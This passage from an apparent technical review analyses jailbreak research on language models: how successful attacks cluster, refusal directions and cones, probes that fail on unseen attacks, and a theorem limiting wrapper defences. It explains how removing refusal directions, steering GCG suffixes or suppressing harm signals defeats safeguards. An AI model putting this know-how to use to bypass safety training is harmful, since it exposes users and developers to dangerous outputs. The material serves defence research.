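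A researcher could also test close variants of the prompt stored in each cell, which would show whether it has many working neighbours or is isolated. *PatchBench* (2026) tests variants of known jailbreaks. It generates 19 harmful variants of the original request, including ten paraphrases, two translations and several changes of spelling and punctuation, along with harmless prompts that resemble it.

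Success rates still wouldn't show whether the jailbreaks in one cell connect to those in the next. Showing a connection requires a chain of successful rewrites. MAP-Elites produces much of the necessary record as it runs, because it creates most prompts by altering an earlier one. If Munshi and colleagues logged each prompt's parents and scores, they could trace two jailbreaks back to a common ancestor and check whether every prompt along the way also succeeded. If so, those prompts form a path between the two jailbreaks, but if the model refused any of them, the chain shows only that the search crossed a gap.

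The nearest published work on chains is Shelar and Desell's *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), which groups prompts without a grid. Two prompts belong to the same group if a chain of prompts links them, each close enough to the next, even if the two ends are very different. Shelar and Desell tried two measures of closeness on an archive of 3,139 prompts. When they compared the prompts' embeddings, most groups stayed on one topic. When they used a model that judges whether one text implies another, they got a few large groups that mixed several topics, even after they adjusted the thresholds so that both measures linked the same share of pairs.

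The number of connected groups depends on what counts as a small step. The chains of prompts that form a group can also include prompts that drew harmless answers, because the method links prompts by their text, regardless of how the model responded. Applying the method only to prompts that succeed repeatedly, with several measures of closeness, would give a first count of separate groups of text jailbreaks.

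## Whether different attacks share one region inside the model

Grouping prompts by wording can miss similarities that appear only inside the model. A role-play script and a string of odd characters share no words, but they may both succeed by weakening the same internal signal. If so, one change to the model could stop both, whereas attacks that exploit separate weaknesses would each need their own fix.

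### How researchers study internal states

At each layer, a token's activations often form a vector of about 4,000 numbers. Researchers usually record this vector near the end of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun to answer. They then compare attacks in several ways:

- Projection reduces the vectors to a few coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the directions in which the vectors vary most, and a plot of the top two or three shows whether attacks cluster.
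- A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the vector whether a jailbreak will succeed. If it also works on types of attack missing from its training data, those attacks probably have something in common.
- An intervention changes the vector while the model is running. If the answer changes too, the altered feature helps to cause the behaviour.

A projection can hide differences, just as two distant cities can share a latitude. A probe may rely on a feature that correlates with a jailbreak's success without causing it. Interventions test cause and effect, but they can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. The vector at one token is only part of the model's state, because later layers also draw on the vectors of earlier tokens. Two prompts can therefore have the same vector at the final token in one layer and still get different answers.

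### One direction for refusal

The best-known evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and took the difference:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

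They computed this vector at every layer and at several token positions just after the request, then kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests. To remove the direction from an activation $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. If $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, for example, the activation $(3, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$.

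The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests without intervention, but largely stopped refusing when the direction was removed at every layer and token. Adding $r$ at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. Removing the direction had little effect on other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

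These interventions act directly on the activations, so they don't show that jailbreak prompts work in the same way. Arditi and colleagues checked this for one adversarial suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly active for the plain requests and stayed active with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, its activation fell to about the level seen for harmless requests. The eight attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues stress that one suffix on one model can't show how suffixes work in general.

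### Successful attacks move towards harmless prompts

In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *FORCE*, compared many more attack prompts. They used PCA to project the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts onto a plane, and found the centre of each group. They then projected jailbreaks made by GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR onto the same plane and measured how far each set lay from the harmless centre, along the line joining the two centres.

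| Model | Before the attack | GCG: failed / succeeded | AutoDAN: failed / succeeded | PAIR: failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.0 | 72.6 / 45.5 | 74.9 / 46.1 | 37.5 / 28.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 49.3 / 27.9 | 38.9 / 29.2 | 26.7 / 24.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 | 41.7 / 39.4 | 44.7 / 35.1 | 29.3 / 27.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 71.5 | 40.7 / 38.3 | 61.0 / 43.5 | 33.9 / 35.9 |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, successful attacks were on average closer to the harmless prompts than failed attacks were. The exception is PAIR on Gemma 7B. Lin and colleagues explain that this model had no explicit safety training and barely separates harmful from harmless prompts. The difference between the two kinds of prompt accounts for only 8% of the variance in its activations, compared with at least 43% for Llama 2 7B.

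They also tested whether the movement helps attacks succeed. When they changed GCG's objective to push prompts towards the centre of the harmless prompts, its success rate on Llama 2 13B rose from 26.15% to 62.31%.

Distance from the harmless centre isn't enough to predict success. In all four models in the table, the failed PAIR prompts were closer to the harmless centre than the successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts. Some of the failed prompts may no longer have conveyed the original request, since Lin and colleagues counted off-topic answers as failures. A jailbreak has to resemble a harmless prompt in one respect and still convey the harmful request, so the attack region can't be everything on the harmless side of a line.

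*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested whether different types of attack share a mechanism. For each type, it computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activations when a plain request is turned into a jailbreak. In PCA plots, the changes clustered by type of attack. But the vectors of different types pointed partly in the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

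The researchers then took 20 successful prompts of each type and subtracted one type's vector while the model processed them. The average success rate fell to between 0 and 14%, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57 to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Even the vector from GCG's unreadable suffixes blocked role-play attacks.

Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves a prompt back towards the plain request, which the model refuses. The vectors may share a component that points away from the plain request and differ in everything else. This would explain why the attacks Ball and colleagues tested form separate clusters but respond to the same intervention.

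### From one direction to a cone

Averaging gives one direction even if several would work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead. They looked for a set of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every mixture with no negative weights also controls refusal:

$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}, \text{ excluding the zero vector}$$

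This set is a cone. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane between two arrows at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and removing them from the model one at a time. More of these directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, though this decline was smaller in larger Qwen models than in small ones.

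Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore count two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once made more jailbreaks succeed, and removing four or more worked better than removing the single averaged direction. Prompts with GCG suffixes optimised to suppress one of these independent directions jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

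Finding several refusal directions does not show that there are several attack regions. The cone is connected, because the straight line between any two directions in it stays inside it. It also describes changes to the model's activations, whereas an attack region consists of inputs. Because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction for the same target answers, they may also have missed other mechanisms.

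In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from crime and hate speech to requests too vague to answer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet on Gemma 2 9B, adding any of the 11 at the strength they used made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% of the benign ones. Many directions can evidently make a model refuse almost everything, so when one attack's vector blocks another attack, as in the experiments by Ball and colleagues, the two attacks may have less in common than it seems.

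Removing directions revealed more differences. On Gemma 2, removing the direction for any one category reversed at most 14% of refusals, while removing a direction computed from all 11 categories reversed 81%. The gap was smaller on Llama 3 8B (at most 39% versus 70%) and on Qwen 7B (at most 74% versus 87%). Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of common features, with additional features for particular topics and styles.

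### Where different attacks end up

A model can answer a harmful request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but still doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions inside the model for recognising harm and for refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises their work as showing that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

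*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares successful jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B using these two directions. The table shows the signals at layer 27, just before the model begins to answer.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (the model plays an unrestricted persona) | active | suppressed |
| PAIR (reworded requests) | suppressed | active |
| CodeAttack (requests hidden in computer code) | suppressed | suppressed |

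PAIR's row is hard to explain with a single refusal direction, because the model complied even though that direction was active. The number of groups also depends on the layer and on whether the model has begun to answer. At layer 12 the two directions nearly coincide, so the attacks can't differ in this way there. Once the model begins to answer, DAN and PAIR cluster together with ordinary harmful answers, while CodeAttack remains separate.

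These three clusters could still belong to one connected region. If we assume, as a simplification, that the model refuses only when both signals are above 0.5, the attack region is an L shape covering every point where at least one signal is 0.5 or lower. With harmfulness as the first coordinate, DAN might sit at (0.9, 0.2), PAIR at (0.2, 0.9) and CodeAttack at (0.2, 0.2). The straight line from DAN to PAIR passes through (0.55, 0.55), where the model refuses, but a route through CodeAttack stays inside the region. Harmless prompts also lie in the corner where both signals are low, and Chua and colleagues found CodeAttack close to them. Nobody has shown that working jailbreaks exist all along such a route.

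Plots with more types of attack show a similar spread. *TERM* plots seven attack families on Llama 3.1 8B in three PCA dimensions and compares each with four sets of benign prompts. The families differ in location and spread, and some overlap with benign prompts. According to the paper, though, these plots alone can't establish whether a shared safety direction exists in the full activation space.

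*GUARD-SLM* (2026) reports that optimised jailbreaks form clear clusters at every layer, generally farther from harmless prompts than plain harmful requests are. Lin and colleagues found that successful attacks were closer to harmless prompts than plain harmful requests were, but they measured only along the line between the harmful and harmless centres. An attack can move towards harmless prompts along that line while moving away from them in other directions. *GUARD-SLM* also uses t-SNE, a plotting method that shows which points are close neighbours but often distorts the distances between clusters.

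Some attacks may exploit specific parts of a model. *ASGuard* (2025) identified particular attention heads in Llama 3.1 linked to jailbreaks that change the tense of a request. Probes on the outputs of two of these heads distinguished past from present tense with 73% and 77% accuracy. There is no obvious reason for attacks that append a suffix of odd characters to depend on the same heads.

### Whether a probe recognises an unfamiliar attack

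If all successful jailbreaks shared an easily detectable feature, a probe trained on some of them should recognise the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), using 10,800 jailbreak attempts based on 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained three kinds of probe to predict, from the model's activations at a prompt's last token, whether the prompt would succeed.

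The probes worked well when tested on methods included in their training data. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. The table gives the average accuracy of each type of probe on the method left out.

| Model | Known methods | Unseen: linear | Unseen: transformer | Unseen: small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | at least 70% | 47% | 61% | 52% |
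| Llama 3.1 8B | over 80% | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | over 80% | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | over 80% | 79% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | at least 70% | 41% | 48% | 51% |

The probes transferred fairly well only on Ministral, which has no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attack methods exploit different features, though they don't rule out a universal feature that their probes failed to detect.

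The low accuracy may partly reflect a difference in success rates between the training and held-out data. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, but most of the held-out sets contain 300 prompts, which suggests that they include every attempt with that method. On Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful method worked only 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time. The probes averaged 55 to 64% accuracy, which means they often predicted success for prompts that failed.

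A probe could make that mistake even if it had found a shared feature, because a new attack method might push the scores of all its prompts past the threshold. A better test would compare the probe's scores for successful and failed prompts within the new method. If the successful prompts scored higher, the feature would carry over to the new method and only the threshold would need adjusting.

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change the models' activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. They raised the average compliance rate from 21.0% to 41.0%, or cut it to 4.8%, using the small neural network probe. What this probe learned from jailbreaks therefore affects compliance, even though it often misclassifies jailbreaks that use methods it wasn't trained on.

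### Persistent homology

A plot of two or three coordinates leaves out most of an activation vector. Persistent homology, a method from topology, instead uses distances in the full space. It describes the shape of a cloud of points by recording how its clusters and loops change with scale.

Take five points: the corners of a square at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and a distant point at (4, 0). Link any two points once the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $\varepsilon$ grow from zero:

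1. At $\varepsilon = 0$, there are no links, so the five points form five clusters.
2. At $\varepsilon = 1$, links appear along the four sides of the square. The corners merge into one cluster, and the links form a loop around an empty centre.
3. At $\varepsilon \approx 1.41$, links also join the opposite corners. The method fills in a triangle wherever three points are all linked, so the square fills up and the loop disappears.
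4. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the distant point links to (1, 0). Only one cluster remains from then on.

The result is a barcode, whose bars show the scales at which each feature appears and disappears. The five cluster bars all start at 0. Three end at 1, one ends at 3, and one never ends. The single loop bar runs from 1 to 1.41. A long bar means that a feature persists over a wide range of scales. Doubling every coordinate would double the length of every finite bar without changing the shape, so bars can end later simply because the points are farther apart.

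Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied this method to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer they studied, they drew 64 clouds of 4,096 activations from normal inputs and 64 from adversarial ones, with one activation per input. The adversarial clouds were generally more spread out and had fewer loops, which appeared at larger scales and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression".

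The pattern has exceptions. The difference in loop count reversed at the last layer of Phi-3-mini, and the difference in how long loops lasted reversed at the last layer of Mixtral. Loop count showed no consistent trend in Llama 3 70B, the largest model.

A simple classifier perfectly distinguished normal clouds from adversarial ones using their barcodes. But each cloud contained 4,096 inputs, so the classifier isn't a detector for single prompts. Each set of 64 clouds also required 262,144 draws from a collection of only about 62,000 examples, so the training and test clouds shared many inputs.

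These results are weak evidence about jailbreaks as a group, because Fay and colleagues studied prompt injection and models trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. The prompt injection clouds also mix attacks that the model carried out with ones it ignored or refused. In the middle layers, attacks the model refused varied along fewer directions than those it carried out, so a cloud of only successful attacks might have a different shape.

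Even a barcode of successful jailbreaks wouldn't show whether they form one connected region, because a sample can have a different shape from the region it comes from. In the five-point example, the distant point might lie in a separate region, or it might belong to the same region as the square, with no samples in between. A gap narrower than the usual distance between samples wouldn't appear in the barcode. A barcode can suggest where a gap might be, but a researcher still has to test the inputs in between.

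### What this would mean for a patch

If all jailbreaks had to weaken one internal signal, a developer who protected that signal against one known attack would also block others that nobody had reported. Flagging prompts with a weak refusal signal wouldn't be enough, though. In the suffix experiment by Arditi and colleagues, the successful attacks had refusal signals similar to those of harmless requests, so a filter based on the signal would block both. The defence would have to keep the signal from weakening or use a different signal. Chua and colleagues found that models still produce an internal signal of harm while writing harmful content, even after a jailbreak has hidden the harm in the request. They train models to refuse in response to that signal too.

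If attacks rely on different mechanisms, a patch for one does not block the others. In the L-shaped example, strengthening the refusal signal for role-play prompts would block DAN, but PAIR would still work because it suppresses the harmfulness signal instead. An attacker would have to switch methods, since small changes to a blocked DAN prompt would no longer help. A monitor trained on known attacks could also miss new ones, as the probes in the Kirch study did.

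The evidence best fits the view that many attacks share a shift away from refusal but produce it in different ways. If so, a patch aimed at the shared shift should stop many unfamiliar attacks, but not all. For example, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that bypassing the layers most affected by jailbreaks stopped 78 of 100 attacks and left 94 of 100 benign prompts unharmed. Bypassing only the attention components stopped 61 attacks. The paper notes that attacks that spread their influence over many layers may escape.

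Neither a shared direction nor a set of separate clusters shows whether an attacker can move gradually from one jailbreak to another. To test this, a researcher could take two successful jailbreaks for the same request, such as a DAN prompt and a PAIR prompt, and blend their activations at the last token, much as *FORCE* did with images. If the model answered the request at every blend, the two states would be connected at that layer. If it refused at some blends, the researcher would have to try curved paths before calling the states separate. An attacker could use a connection between internal states only if real prompts produced the states along the path.

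## Whether a filter in front of the model can remove a region

Unlike a defence that protects a signal inside the model, a wrapper defence leaves the model unchanged and rewrites each prompt before the model processes it. An ideal wrapper would make every prompt in the attack region safe and leave all other prompts as they are. In April 2026, Bhatt and colleagues proved that no wrapper can do this perfectly if it must also rewrite similar prompts in similar ways.

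### What the theorem covers

Let $f(x)$ be the harm score of the model's answer to input $x$, and let $\tau$ be a threshold. An input is safe if its score is below $\tau$ and unsafe if its score is above $\tau$. A wrapper is a function $D$ that turns each input $x$ into another input, $D(x)$. Bhatt and colleagues consider three properties:

- The wrapper is continuous if a small enough change to an input makes only a small change to its rewritten version.
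- It preserves utility if $D(x) = x$ for every safe input.
- It is complete if $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every input, so that every result is strictly safe.

No wrapper can have all three properties if the space of inputs is connected, the harm score is continuous, and there is at least one safe input and one unsafe input.

Here, "connected" describes the space of all inputs. The attack region may be in one piece or many, so the theorem is not evidence that jailbreaks form a connected region.

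If the harm score $f$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, every input within a distance of $(f(p)-\tau)/L$ of an input $p$ that scores above the threshold $\tau$ is also unsafe. On the behaviour map of Llama-3-8B, the estimated $L$ is 6.75, so all inputs within 0.074, or nearly two cells, of an input with the maximum score of 1 would be unsafe. In a continuous space with a continuous score, an attack above the threshold is therefore never a single point, though the unsafe region around it may be small and far from any other.

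The proof takes five steps:

1. Take a series of inputs that the wrapper leaves unchanged and that come closer and closer to some input $z$. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must leave $z$ unchanged too.
2. The wrapper leaves every safe input unchanged. By step 1, it also leaves unchanged any input that a series of safe inputs approaches.
3. Because the score is continuous, a small enough change to a safe input gives another safe input. In a connected space, a set with this property has an edge that lies outside the set, unless the set is empty or fills the whole space. So some series of safe inputs approaches an input $z$ that is not safe.
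4. The scores along that series are all below $\tau$, so $f(z)$ can't be above $\tau$. It can't be below $\tau$ either, since $z$ is not safe. Therefore $f(z) = \tau$.
5. By step 2, $D(z) = z$. The model receives $z$ as it stands, with a score of exactly $\tau$, so the wrapper is not complete.

Bhatt and colleagues also give a shorter argument. A wrapper with all three properties would be a retraction, which is a continuous map of a space onto part of itself that keeps every point of that part in place. In a space like this one, that part must contain its own boundary. No such wrapper can exist, because the safe region doesn't contain its boundary.

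They checked the theory with Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The files contain about 360 theorems, leave no step unproved and use only Lean's three standard axioms. The mathematics is therefore settled, but how well its assumptions describe real prompts and defences is still an open question.

### Two examples on a line

The theorem guarantees only one failure, at an input that scores exactly on the threshold. How much that matters depends on where the unsafe inputs lie, as two examples with inputs between 0 and 1 show.

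Suppose the harm score equals the input, so $f(x) = x$, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper $D(x) = \min(x, 0.5)$ leaves inputs up to 0.5 unchanged and maps every larger input to 0.5. It is continuous, and none of its outputs exceed the threshold. But it maps half of all inputs to exactly 0.5, so it isn't complete.

If real harm begins only at 0.51, this failure is harmless. *The Engineering Prescription*, a page on the theorem's companion website, therefore advises developers to choose a threshold at which the model still gives a polite refusal. But with such a margin, the wrapper needlessly rewrites prompts that score between 0.50 and 0.51.

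**The hump.** Now let the harm peak in the middle:

$$f(x) = 1 - 2\,|x - 0.5|$$

With the same threshold, inputs between 0.25 and 0.75 are unsafe, and 0.5 is the worst, with a score of 1. The wrapper must leave 0.25 and 0.75 unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, its output must take every value between 0.25 and 0.75 as the input moves from one to the other. So it maps some input in that range to 0.5. A safety margin doesn't help, because this failure is at the highest score, not at the threshold. That input may have been one of the milder unsafe ones, in which case the wrapper makes the answer worse.

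A steep wrapper can make the crossing very short. It sends the left part of the unsafe stretch to 0.25 and the right part to 0.75, and its output rises from 0.25 to 0.75 across a narrow band between the two parts. If $K$ is the wrapper's Lipschitz constant, the band must be at least $0.5/K$ wide.

| Wrapper's Lipschitz constant $K$ | Smallest share of inputs that come out unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change to any input) | 50% |
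| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.1% |

The same thing happens in more dimensions when safe inputs surround an unsafe island. A standard theorem of topology implies that if a continuous wrapper leaves the surrounding inputs unchanged, it must still send at least one input to each point of the island, including the most unsafe one. Scattered attacks are therefore no easier for such a wrapper to remove than a connected region. They may be harder, because a wrapper can sometimes flatten a large region to the threshold if the region extends to the edge of the input space, as on the slope.

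The share of inputs that come out unsafe can be tiny, though. In $n$ dimensions, the theorem guarantees only that their volume is at least $1/K^n$ of the island's. Ordinary users would be very unlikely to hit such a small region, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a formula for this difference. If attackers make up a share $\alpha$ of all uses and succeed with probability $\sigma$, and each success does damage of at least $\lambda$, the expected damage per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however rarely ordinary prompts go wrong. For example, if one use in 100,000 is by an attacker, half of the attacks succeed and each success does at least 1 million dollars of damage, the lower bound is 5 dollars per use. The success rate $\sigma$ depends on how hard the remaining inputs are to find, which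 the theorem about wrappers doesn't address.

### How far the failure spreads

With limits on how fast the score and the wrapper can change, Bhatt and colleagues prove more about the inputs near $z$. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the harm score. The wrapper leaves $z$ in place, so it sends an input at distance $d$ from $z$ to somewhere within $Kd$ of $z$. The score there can differ from $\tau$ by at most $LKd$, which gives

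$$f(D(x)) \ge \tau - LK\,\operatorname{dist}(x, z)$$

This limits how far below the threshold the wrapper can push an input near $z$, but it doesn't show that any input stays above the threshold. On the slope, where $L$ and $K$ are both 1, the input 0.7 must come out with a score of at least 0.3, and it comes out at 0.5. The paper's bound on the volume of inputs just below the threshold doesn't measure a failure either, since nearly all of these are safe inputs that the wrapper was supposed to leave unchanged.

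Their strongest result does identify inputs that stay unsafe. It uses another rate, $\ell$, the most that the score changes per unit of distance when the wrapper moves an input. An input that starts at distance $d$ from $z$ ends up within $Kd$ of it, so the wrapper moves the input by at most $(K+1)d$. This lowers the input's score by at most $\ell(K+1)d$, so any input whose original score exceeds $\tau + \ell(K+1)d$ stays unsafe.

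Such inputs exist if the score rises from $z$ at a rate $G$ greater than $\ell(K+1)$. For example, if $G = 5$, $\ell = 1$ and $K = 1$, an input 0.1 away from $z$ in the direction of the rise scores 0.5 above the threshold. The wrapper can lower the score by at most 0.2, which leaves it at least 0.3 above the threshold.

The condition is hard to meet. $K$ is at least 1 because the wrapper leaves safe inputs unchanged, so the score has to rise more than twice as fast as the wrapper lowers it. A wrapper that moves inputs straight downhill has $\ell = L$, so the condition can't hold. This is the case on the slope, and also on the hump for every wrapper in the table except the one that changes nothing. Some inputs on the hump still come out unsafe, but that is because safe stretches lie on both sides of them.

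The condition is equivalent to $K < K^*$, where $K^* = G/\ell - 1$. In the numerical example, $K^*$ is 4. Above this value, the theorem no longer rules out success. *Defense Dilemma (K\*)*, another page on the companion website, adds that a steeper wrapper has a wider band of barely changed inputs around $z$. The inequality for $f(D(x))$ implies the opposite, because it guarantees outputs within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold only for inputs within $\varepsilon/(LK)$ of $z$, a distance that shrinks as $K$ grows.

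Bhatt and colleagues extend the theorem in three directions:

- In a conversation with several turns, the argument applies afresh to each turn that has both safe and unsafe inputs. It makes no difference whether the wrapper takes the earlier turns into account.
- If the wrapper is random, the argument applies to the average score of its outputs. When that average is continuous and matches the original score on safe inputs, it equals $\tau$ at some input. Either the wrapper always gives a score of exactly $\tau$ there, or it sometimes gives a higher one.
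- In a chain of tools, Lipschitz constants multiply, so five steps with a constant of 2 have a combined constant of 32.

Bhatt and colleagues expect longer chains to have a wider band of failures, though they didn't test this. But a longer chain has a larger constant, which loosens their inequality, so their theorem rules out less.

### Ways out

A filter that refuses prompts above some cut-off isn't continuous, because it can pass one of two nearly identical prompts and block the other. In the slope example, a wrapper that sends every input from 0.5 upwards to 0 makes everything strictly safe and changes no safe input, but it is discontinuous at 0.5.

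*Limitations & Counter-examples*, also from the companion website, lists blocklists, classifiers, systems that can refuse, output filters and human review among the defences that the theorem doesn't cover. But Bhatt and colleagues' introduction gives classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the defences they have in mind. A real classifier still makes mistakes about where to jump, but the theorem can't be used to work out how many.

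On the slope, a continuous wrapper can be complete if it is allowed to change safe prompts slightly. For example, $D(x) = 0.9\min(x, 0.5)$ is complete because its highest output is 0.45, and it moves no safe input by more than 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues cover wrappers that change safe scores by up to $\varepsilon$, but prove only that some output scores at least $\tau - \varepsilon$, and such an output can be safe. On the hump, small changes don't help, because the wrapper's outputs still have to pass through the unsafe prompts between the two safe stretches.

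Real prompts are discrete strings, so the space they form isn't connected and step 3 of the proof fails. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove the weaker result that a wrapper that is complete and preserves utility must send at least two different inputs to the same output.

*From Discrete to Continuous*, a companion page that answers this objection, gives an example with four prompts that score 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, a developer can replace both unsafe prompts with the first safe one. Every output is then safe, and both safe prompts are unchanged. Three of the four prompts now reach the model as the same input, so the developer must record attacks before the wrapper replaces them. Bhatt and colleagues describe this merging as how a defence works, not as a failure.

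The discrete and continuous arguments lead to different conclusions, although the companion page says they lead to the same one. A perfect wrapper is impossible in the continuous case but easy to write down in the discrete case. The page correctly notes that a continuous score on a connected space can always be fitted to a finite set of scored prompts, and that the theorem then applies to the fitted score. However, the input $z$ in the theorem may be a vector between tokens that nobody can type.

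*Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, an earlier version of the work by Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), extends the claim to token strings under a more general condition. It assumes that the inputs a wrapper leaves unchanged are not exactly the safe ones. Since the wrapper leaves every safe input unchanged, this is the same as assuming that it also leaves unchanged some input that is not safe, which is the conclusion to be proved.

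Images are closer to the continuous case, but a wrapper can still send adjacent pixel levels to widely separated ones. If the input on the hump has only 256 evenly spaced levels, a wrapper can send level 127 to level 63 and level 128 to level 192, which are both safe. This requires a Lipschitz constant of only 129.

Further training changes the harm score $f$, and the theorem doesn't limit that change. Bhatt and colleagues prove only that if training changes every score by at most $\varepsilon$, inputs that scored above $\tau + \varepsilon$ stay unsafe. Training that removes the worst jailbreaks therefore has to change their scores a lot. The map of GPT-5-Mini had no red cells, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

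### Three wrappers on Llama-3-8B

The team behind the behaviour maps, whose members also worked on the theorem, tested three defences on Llama-3-8B: a perplexity filter, which looks for improbable text; a paraphraser, which rewords each prompt using the language model T5; and a "constitutional" rewriter, which revises prompts according to written principles. They mapped the model again with each defence in place.

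| Defence | Estimated $K$ | Filled cells, share of grid | Red cells, share of filled cells | Red cells, approximate number | Red cells, share of grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.0% | 93.9% | 370 | 59% |
| Perplexity filter | 21.39 | 52.6% | 94.2% | 310 | 50% |
| Paraphraser | 22.95 | 50.9% | 89.0% | 283 | 45% |
| Constitutional rewriter | 13.14 | 18.7% | 91.5% | 107 | 17% |

The mapping team reports that no result violated the theoretical bound, but with these constants no result could have. For the perplexity filter, an unsafe prompt one cell (0.04) away from the nearest safe prompt must come out with a score of at least

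$$0.5 - 6.75 \times 21.39 \times 0.04 \approx -5.3$$

Harm scores run from 0 to 1, so they always satisfy this bound. The corresponding figure for the constitutional rewriter is about −3.0. For the perplexity filter, the bound is above zero only within 0.0035 of a safe prompt, less than a tenth of a cell.

The team also says a basin will persist if its scores exceed the threshold by more than $\ell(K+1)$. The smallest excess was 0.375. But this is a difference in score, while $\ell(K+1)$ is a rate of change per unit of distance, so the two can't be compared. Even if they could, the condition would hold for the constitutional rewriter only if $\ell$ were below 0.027, which would mean a wrapper that hardly lowers harm at all.

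The large values of $K$ also make it doubtful that the theorem applies to these defences. A $K$ of 21.39 means that somewhere the filter moves two prompts more than 21 times as far apart as they were. Prompts in neighbouring cells would end up 0.86 apart, which is most of the map's width. On a grid, any rewriting rule has a finite $K$, even one full of jumps, so measuring $K$ doesn't show that a defence is continuous. A perplexity filter normally has a jump, because it blocks a prompt outright when the text is too improbable. Paraphrasing normally rewords safe prompts too, but the theorem assumes that a defence leaves them unchanged.

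The mapping team concludes that basins shift and contract but persist, and emphasises that the share of red cells barely changed. That share leaves out empty cells, so it stayed at 91.5% under the constitutional rewriter even though most of the map emptied and the number of red cells fell by 71%. Peak scores stayed near 1.0 under all three defences, so each let at least one very harmful answer through. This is good evidence that none of them emptied the attack region, but it doesn't show that the region stayed the same size.

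An empty cell may mean that the defence worked there or that the search never explored it. The published settings include a minimum quality of 0.05 for an empty cell. If the search stores a prompt only when its harm score reaches that minimum, a cell where every answer is harmless stays blank, just like an unexplored one. The rewriter may also have hampered the search and left more of the map unexplored.

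The team also tracked each of the original 370 red cells and reports that 76.5% stayed red behind the perplexity filter, 70.0% behind the paraphraser and 27.3% behind the constitutional rewriter. The rest either fell below the threshold or were missing from the new map. The constitutional rewriter cleared nearly three quarters of the red area if all the missing cells were safe, but it may have cleared much less if they were just unexplored. Testing new prompts in the missing cells would help to separate the two explanations.

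### The validation runs

Bhatt and colleagues tried to check the strongest theorem against data. For Llama-3-8B, they estimated from the published map that the score rises at a rate of about 5 at its steepest crossing of the threshold. They assumed a wrapper that moves each prompt to the nearest safe one, with $\ell$ about 1 and $K$ equal to 1. Since 5 is greater than 2, these figures imply that some prompts stay unsafe. But by definition, such a wrapper leaves no prompt above the threshold, so the constants can't all be right. The error is most likely in $\ell$, because moving a prompt back across the steepest crossing lowers its score at a rate of about 5, not 1.

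Bhatt and colleagues also made new maps of two OpenAI models. The largest run, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, used 400 evaluations and about $15 of model calls. It filled 82 cells, 66 of them unsafe. They then applied several wrappers to the map, looking up each moved cell's score instead of sending rewritten prompts to the model.

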